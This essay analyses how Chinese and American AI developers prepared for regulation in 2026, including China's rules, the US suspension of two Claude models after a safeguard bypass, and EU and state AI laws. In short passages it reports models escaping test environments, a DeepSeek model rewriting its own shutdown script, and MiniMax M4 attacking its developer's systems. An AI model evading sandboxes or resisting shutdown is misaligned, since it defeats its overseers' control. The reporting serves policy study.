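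Regulators have also enforced their rules on content. In 2018 they had app stores temporarily remove the news app Toutiao over inappropriate material. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect. According to the Carnegie researchers, special teams from the Cyberspace Administration also audited how models answered politically sensitive questions.

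Both accounts can be right because they mostly concern different risks. In a post for the University of Cologne, Zhang describes China's approach as strict control of information combined with industry-friendly regulation of everything else. The industry is not in a tolerance phase on political speech. Developers have few specific duties concerning hacking, weapons and loss of human control, so the leniency in these areas comes more from gaps in the rules than from weak enforcement. A crackdown on these risks would require new rules or a very broad reading of existing ones.

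Developers already under supervision could still face a sudden crackdown. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2025 report quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, describes enforcement by the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry as campaign-style and "selective and uneven".

### Content control and dangerous capabilities

It is hard to compare what Chinese developers spend on content review with what they spend on testing models for dangerous capabilities. After the 2018 action against Toutiao, its owner ByteDance said it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Similar figures for testing staff do not seem to be public. ByteDance's number is also a poor guide to AI spending, because most of those reviewers were checking articles and videos.

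China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had a result by launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

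These figures cover only published tests, and companies may have tested many more models privately. The Chinese rules require developers to satisfy the regulator, so even a company that complies very well may have published no results. The count also includes releases from before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests. But if developers had been competing to show they were ready for stricter rules on dangerous capabilities, we would expect more than nine published results at launch.

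Independent ratings were also poor. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and its competitor Zhipu an F for safety. The highest-rated company, Anthropic, got a C+. The institute acknowledged that it graded companies partly on public disclosure, which is less customary in China, and that Chinese developers rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them.

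Sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments in December 2024, around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to Carnegie researchers. The commitments included testing models for risks and setting up safety teams, and closely resembled those that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, which required it to publish a risk framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. DeepSeek, which joined the Chinese commitments, took almost two years to publish a detailed policy.

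Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each warned in its prospectus that changing AI rules could harm its business. These warnings are weak evidence of preparation, because companies routinely disclose known risks to avoid possible claims from investors. A breakdown of safety spending would be much better evidence.

Some of the work developers do to control content also helps with other dangers. A team that can write test questions, train a model to refuse and check the results can do the same for questions about nerve gas. But this work doesn't test whether an AI agent can break into a computer network. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models without the filters on the developer's own service.

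### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, is the clearest case of a Chinese developer giving up a capability. In August 2026, its Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In October, Moonshot announced a more capable successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

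Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing cyberattack material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%, so K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking, and the removal cancelled just a sixth of the improvement.

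Moonshot seems to have lost little commercially, since it says the model rivals the best American ones at coding. Security teams that use such models to find flaws in their own systems also lose something. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's frank account unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights. Even with the weights, outsiders can test only the reduced model, so they must take Moonshot's word for the 90.5%.

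Unlike a filter, the removal stays with the model when someone downloads it. A skilled user could still train the model further on hacking material, and Moonshot could not then recall the weights.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links Moonshot's decision to limit the model to growing fears of AI-powered hacking, not to any expected Chinese rule, though the company may have had both in mind. Moonshot acted before any publicly known Chinese rule required the change, so its spending counts as early investment whatever the motive.

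### How DeepSeek and MiniMax restrict their strongest models

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each, DeepSeek compares a new model with others already available. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish their weights after the usual safety assessment.
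- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the leading models that companies offer only through their own services. They need further analysis and safeguards.
- L3 models match or beat those leading models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

An internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, security, legal and product, and may invite outside experts.

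The levels depend on what competitors release. If a DeepSeek model scores 80 on a hacking test when the best open-weight model scores 75, DeepSeek's model is at L2 or above. If Moonshot then releases a model that scores 82, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. The rationale is that a release adds little danger if attackers can already download something better. But if several developers reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

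The policy is more demanding about testing. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will run tests without the safeguards that protect its online service (Liu, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). A recent outside test showed why this matters. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Concordia published this about a week before DeepSeek released its policy, which is too little time to design one, although the result may have affected when DeepSeek released it.

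DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published in a voluntary framework. It also uses the term "systemic risk" from the EU's AI Act and covers nearly the same four dangers as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. DeepSeek may therefore have been preparing for regulators in Brussels at least as much as for those in Beijing. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and DeepSeek has not yet had to show that it would keep its own.

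At about the same time, MiniMax held back some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to a limited group of approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes, escaped from a test environment and attacked the company's own systems.

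MiniMax strengthened its internal security because a test had shown that its own model could attack the company. It built this safety capacity without needing a regulator to identify the danger.

### Official signals in 2026

In 2026, the government gave developers several reasons to expect tighter rules. In May, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, the agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions. In July, President Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". That month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that state bodies were building a safety benchmark, though their concerns included data leaks and false answers as well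 as more dramatic risks.

In September, TC260 published a new version of its voluntary guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. The framework includes guidelines for developers and an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but it still calls innovation and development the first priority.

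In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But developers' immediate work is mostly to find out which of their exports need a licence, which improves their ability to comply but does little for safety.

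On 3 November, the planning agency said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin noted that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. A senior diplomat had already told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader legislation.

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that it does not call for slowing down. A *Qiushi* essay also carries less weight than a Politburo decision like the one that preceded the antitrust cases of 2021.

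The courts have given developers a more practical reason to prepare. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarises an opinion from the Supreme People's Court that makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers have a greater duty of care relative to that of users as a system becomes more autonomous. A developer that has tested an agent thoroughly and kept good records should therefore be better able to defend itself.

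Developers can now guess much of what a stricter Chinese rule would require, including tests for cyberattacks and weapons, ways to stop an agent, and human control over its decisions. TC260's guidance is useful here because its 2024 tests for generative AI later became a national standard. Developers know much less about when such a rule will come or how strictly agencies will enforce it. An accident could make the rule come sooner and its enforcement stricter. China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, so officials have at least considered a serious AI incident.

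### Did the memory of 2020–2022 matter?

The most visible safety steps came from three start-ups, although Alibaba and Tencent had plenty of money and the most direct experience of the platform crackdown. If memories of the crackdown had led companies to invest in safety, the companies it hit should have moved first. DeepSeek and Moonshot began in 2023, after the crackdown had eased, and MiniMax began in late 2021. Their founders knew what had happened to Ant and Didi, but so did everyone else in the industry.

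The comparison is imperfect because the start-ups publish the weights of very capable models, which makes misuse a more urgent problem for them. They also had more immediate reasons to act, since Moonshot's previous model had evaded a British test environment and MiniMax's new one had attacked the company's own systems. None of the three is known to have said it feared another crackdown.

The timing doesn't suggest long preparation. Chinese developers rarely published safety results until at least mid-September 2026, although TC260 had warned about loss of control since 2024. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax then announced restrictions within about seven weeks, after a series of official signals and alarming test results. They acted before any binding rule covered these dangers, but well after the dangers were known.

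Chinese developers have much more compliance capacity, but most of it is a response to routine supervision with known requirements. A company can't legally launch a public chatbot without passing the content tests, and the same requirement applies to each new service. The crackdown may have made companies take the internet regulator more seriously, though Toutiao's punishment in 2018 had already given them a reason to.

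The memory of the 2020–2022 crackdown probably affected companies' political behaviour most. The Carnegie researchers describe developers as increasingly careful to follow the central government's preferences and more hesitant to act independently on matters such as frontier safety. Zhang says every successful Chinese AI company has political protection from a local government.

The state itself created many of these ties, so they are not just protection that companies sought. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports. These ties may protect DeepSeek from a hostile regulator, but they also make the company easier to control.

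Closer political ties could also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. A developer that follows official priorities will work hard on loss-of-control risks if leaders keep talking about them, and may stop if leaders go back to talking only about growth. Budgets and hiring records from before the summer of 2026 would show whether any company had prepared without prompting from leaders, but Chinese developers have published few such records.

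## The American suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government removed the controls 18 days later. Anthropic had put unusual effort into Fable 5's safeguards before release, so the case offers some evidence on whether such early work protects a frontier developer from sudden enforcement.

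### Federal policy before the order

The second Trump administration began by cutting AI rules. On its first day, in January 2025, it cancelled a requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had written to limit chip exports country by country and to control exports of model weights. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In December 2025 the administration sought to override state AI laws through an executive order, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*.

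Officials became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

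The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide after classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

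The order does not authorise mandatory licences for new models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Federal policy had been permissive mainly because there were few rules to enforce, so the period was a tolerance phase only in a loose sense. AI developers said openly that determined users could bypass any model's safeguards, and no federal agency had stopped a release for that reason.

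### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American company.

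A second dispute was about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

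Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that would use it to defend software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials directed him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

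The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

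Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

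The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's account

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how the government raised it with the company.

| | Government officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Foreign military intelligence might obtain or use the models; the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | The bypass revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
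| Evidence | The government's own assessment of the risks | Spoken evidence of one narrow bypass, and no specific details in the letter |
| Talks before the order | Hours of discussion, in which the company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A call giving the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat |
| Reason for the order | A reluctant last resort after the company's "recklessness" | A misunderstanding |

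The warning about military intelligence comes from Lutnick's letter, as reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) attributes the account of a refusal to David Sacks, a White House adviser. The accusation of recklessness comes from an unnamed senior official in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic's side comes mostly from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the 90-minute deadline comes from a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

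Both sides' accounts imply that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before issuing the order, and that Anthropic did not do so. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic knew enough about the problem to fix it. A company with only 90 minutes and no details can do little except switch the model off.

Anthropic has published much more evidence about the danger than the government has. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's report, says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It also says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is true, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its statement of 12 June, and it had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

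The government may have had reasons beyond this one bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the export control bureau uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a specific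 frontier model.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if someone releases the technology itself.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question is probably not a release. The bureau decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it treats cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Its definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

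The department could reply that a foreign rival might copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the rules already allow a similar risk with object code, which weakens this argument.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might count as such information if they help with a cyberattack. That would support controls on those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, which is disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly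 cover it.

The order was also much broader than the rule it cited. That rule concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of American allies.

The withdrawn Diffusion Rule would have given the department a firmer basis for controlling the export of model weights. But the department would still have had to show that ordinary users in some sense receive the weights, so this order might have been open to challenge even under the rule.

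On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. In the same letter, they asked whether the department had followed the legal process for identifying a new technology to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

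Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied and negotiated. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing that access through the cloud is not a release. The controls ended a week later, so a court may have little reason to decide the question.

### What Anthropic added and what it cost users

By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had made one technical change and promised several others:

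- a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases;
- a team to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers can submit them;
- earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers;
- faster warnings to the government about serious bypasses and misuse;
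- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research with the government;
- work with other companies on a shared security standard and a scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that blocked requests would go to the older Opus 4.8. If 100 in every million coding requests used the bypass, and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the rest, it would stop about 99 of the 100 attempts at misuse and interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests.

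That could be worthwhile if each attempt were dangerous. But by Anthropic's account, the bypass only gave access to routine defensive work that weaker models could do, so the classifier made users' work harder and added very little safety. The classifier is also easy to undo, and Anthropic plans to keep adjusting it to reduce false alarms.

The other promises mostly add to existing work, since Anthropic had for nearly two years been letting the government test models before release. They may last longer than the classifier because government testers would notice if the company stopped giving them access.

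The proposed severity scale has four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has an interest in such a scale, because a low score would have been a reason not to punish it. But an agreed scale would also help other developers predict when the government might act, which they could not do in June.

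### OpenAI's approved customers and the industry's response

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. According to Quartz (2026), the initial group numbered about 20, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

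OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a limited preview. It called the arrangement voluntary but objected to this kind of government process becoming the "long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

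Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. A week later, Kessler made the framework sound less voluntary, telling Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if developers did not follow the path in the June executive order.

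That threat gives developers a reason to build good relations with government testers early, even though the government has published no standard for them to meet. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

Other large developers reacted mainly by working with Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon joined its work on the severity scale. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers were worried about the government's willingness to intervene.

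Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised businesses to find out which of their foreign employees could reach a restricted model and which of their internal tools sent requests to one. These checks would help a business obey another such order, but they would not make any model harder to misuse.

The order could also make companies more secretive. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that companies may cooperate less if disclosing weaknesses leads to recalls. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass privately, and the matter escalated only when Jassy raised it with officials. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". Anthropic did promise to tell the government more, but it made its promises while negotiating to get its models back or just afterwards.

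Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warned investors that the government could take similar action again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company believes such measures could seriously damage its reputation whatever the final outcome. Like the Chinese developers' warnings, this warning shows that Anthropic expects the risk, but it does not show that the company is spending money to reduce it.

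Before the filing became public, Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* suggested checking what the filing said about restricting access by nationality. That is a sensible test of preparation for this particular order, because Anthropic could have kept serving Americans with a working nationality check.

### Did early investment help Anthropic?

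In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyberattacks. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

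None of this prevented the order, so a rival could reasonably decide that such spending offers little protection. Some observers thought Anthropic's caution had made matters worse. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said the company had described its product as a weapon and the government had believed it.

But many of the officials' complaints were about how Anthropic dealt with the government: the additions to the Mythos list, the refusal to withdraw Fable 5 and perhaps the fight with the Pentagon. A company with the same safeguards and better relations might have received only an informal request, as OpenAI did. If rivals conclude this, they may spend more on lobbyists and government liaison without cutting their safety work. The safeguards may also have spared Anthropic something worse, because without them it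 would have been offering Mythos's hacking abilities to the general public.

On a more favourable reading, Anthropic's earlier investment shortened the suspension. Its experts reached Washington within two days, and it trained and tested a new classifier in less than three weeks. Government testers already knew the company and its models. According to Anthropic, they examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A developer without a safeguards team would probably have taken longer to produce a fix.

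However, the 18 days may have depended more on bargaining than on engineering. The talks stalled while Anthropic's experts were in Washington. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, and that chief executive Dario Amodei reduced friction by staying in the background. The government also had a reason to settle, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

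The value of the preparation depends on how long an unprepared company would have been shut down. Anthropic avoided 70% of the lost time if that would have been 60 days, but only 10% if it would have been 20. Nobody yet knows the actual percentage, which is roughly the share of the loss that preparation averts in the investment model.

The best comparison would be a developer with an equally capable model and a similar bypass but much weaker safety work. If the government left that developer alone, or suspended its model for no longer than 18 days, early investment in safety would look nearly useless as protection. A much longer suspension would support the view that early investment helps. OpenAI is not a suitable comparison because it had also invested heavily, using 700,000 GPU hours to attack its own safeguards. It also agreed to the government's request and never had to withdraw a model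 from customers.

Records from inside the negotiations would help too. If the controls ended a day or two after the new classifier passed the government's tests, the speed of the engineering probably mattered. If the classifier was ready by 16 June, politics probably decided when they ended.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic's investment did not stop the order but may have shortened it. That gives developers some reason to keep a team that can fix problems quickly, and a weaker reason to expect stronger safeguards to prevent government intervention.

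### How far the comparison with China goes

The technology blog Interconnected called these events the "Great American Tech 'Crackdown'" and compared Amodei with Jack Ma. Ma criticised China's financial regulators shortly before they stopped Ant's share sale. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares when Amodei published an essay on AI policy, two days before the order.

The timing is weak evidence that Amodei's essay prompted the order, because the Amazon report and the NSA's earlier pressure are enough to explain the date. Ma had attacked regulation, whereas Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Unlike Ant, Anthropic could continue with its share sale, and it published a prospectus in October.

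The two cases are more alike in how the governments acted. In each, a company learned at very short notice that a familiar practice had become unacceptable, and officials privately settled the terms for resuming business. Both governments also relied on informal requests.

But the American action was much smaller than China's crackdown. The formal order covered one company and two models for 18 days, and the government imposed no fine. China's crackdown hit several industries over about 18 months and brought billions of dollars in fines. The June order was as sudden as a crackdown, but the government issued only that order and one request to a competitor, which falls short of action against a whole industry.

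American companies also have more ways to resist. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter within four days, members of both parties questioned it, and another company sued. But courts can be slow and unpredictable. In the separate Pentagon dispute, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, according to Nolan. The export order had ended long before either ruling.

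The small scale is not entirely reassuring, because China's crackdown also began with one company and no fine. But other agencies soon joined in China, whereas in the United States OpenAI's public launch went ahead.

The export control bureau's other work looks more like the uneven enforcement that has often preceded crackdowns elsewhere. As of July, it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures that S&P Global cites. It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

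## What developers built under laws announced in advance

Anthropic had only hours to respond to the June 2026 order. The European Union, California and New York published their AI laws months or years before any penalties could apply. If surprise is what mainly discourages early investment, developers should have prepared much better for these laws. They did prepare, but often only when penalties were close, and most of the preparation visible to outsiders is paperwork.

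### Three laws and their dates

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | August 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Penalties begin | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of global annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
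| Delay or amendment | Code of practice ten weeks late | Legislators weakened it before passage | Governor weakened it before signing |
| Status in December 2026 | Regulators have formally demanded information | In force, with one alleged breach | Not yet in force |

The EU's rules require all providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

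For the first year, these duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says its AI Office spent that year receiving information from developers and discussing their practices with them. This was not quite a tolerance phase, because regulators did not yet have the power to punish anyone and everybody knew when they would get it.

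Developers also had less time than these dates suggest. Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that the code of practice, which explains how to comply, was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The template for the training-data summary followed on 24 July, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

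California gave only three months' notice of SB 53, but the law was hardly a surprise. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after industry lobbying.

California's fine is small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the law's main duties, one violation would cost 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% in Europe. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complains, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that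 late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects as whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that cut the fines and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. For a company that already complies with SB 53, the main addition is a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois has enacted a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Because the laws overlap so much, it will be hard to tell which preparations developers made for New York.

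### Training-data summaries and the two European dates

Europe's training-data summaries are the best test of when developers prepare, because the duty to publish them began in August 2025, a year before the penalties. A company responding to the duty would have published its summaries from then, while one responding to the penalties could have waited until the summer of 2026.

Most large developers waited to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3 after the duty to publish began, but neither company provided a proper summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) counted only four providers with summaries in March 2026, all for small or open-source models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data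 Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found nothing usable from OpenAI, Google or xAI that month, and suggested that they were exploiting the Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

The number of published summaries then rose quickly. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80, with another 46 missing. Part of the increase comes from new models and longer searching, since companies often put the summaries in obscure places. The share missing has hardly changed, at 34% in August and 37% in the later count. But the large developers went from no summaries to several each within five months, which suggests that the start of penalties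 mattered much more than the start of the duty.

Secrecy is a more likely reason for the delay than cost. A detailed summary could help competitors and give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so a company that published early would have taken on these risks a year sooner and gained little in return. Cost can't explain the delay because, as Blankvoort and colleagues point out, small teams of researchers and open-source developers published good summaries, and one from the Swiss AI Initiative scored straight A's.

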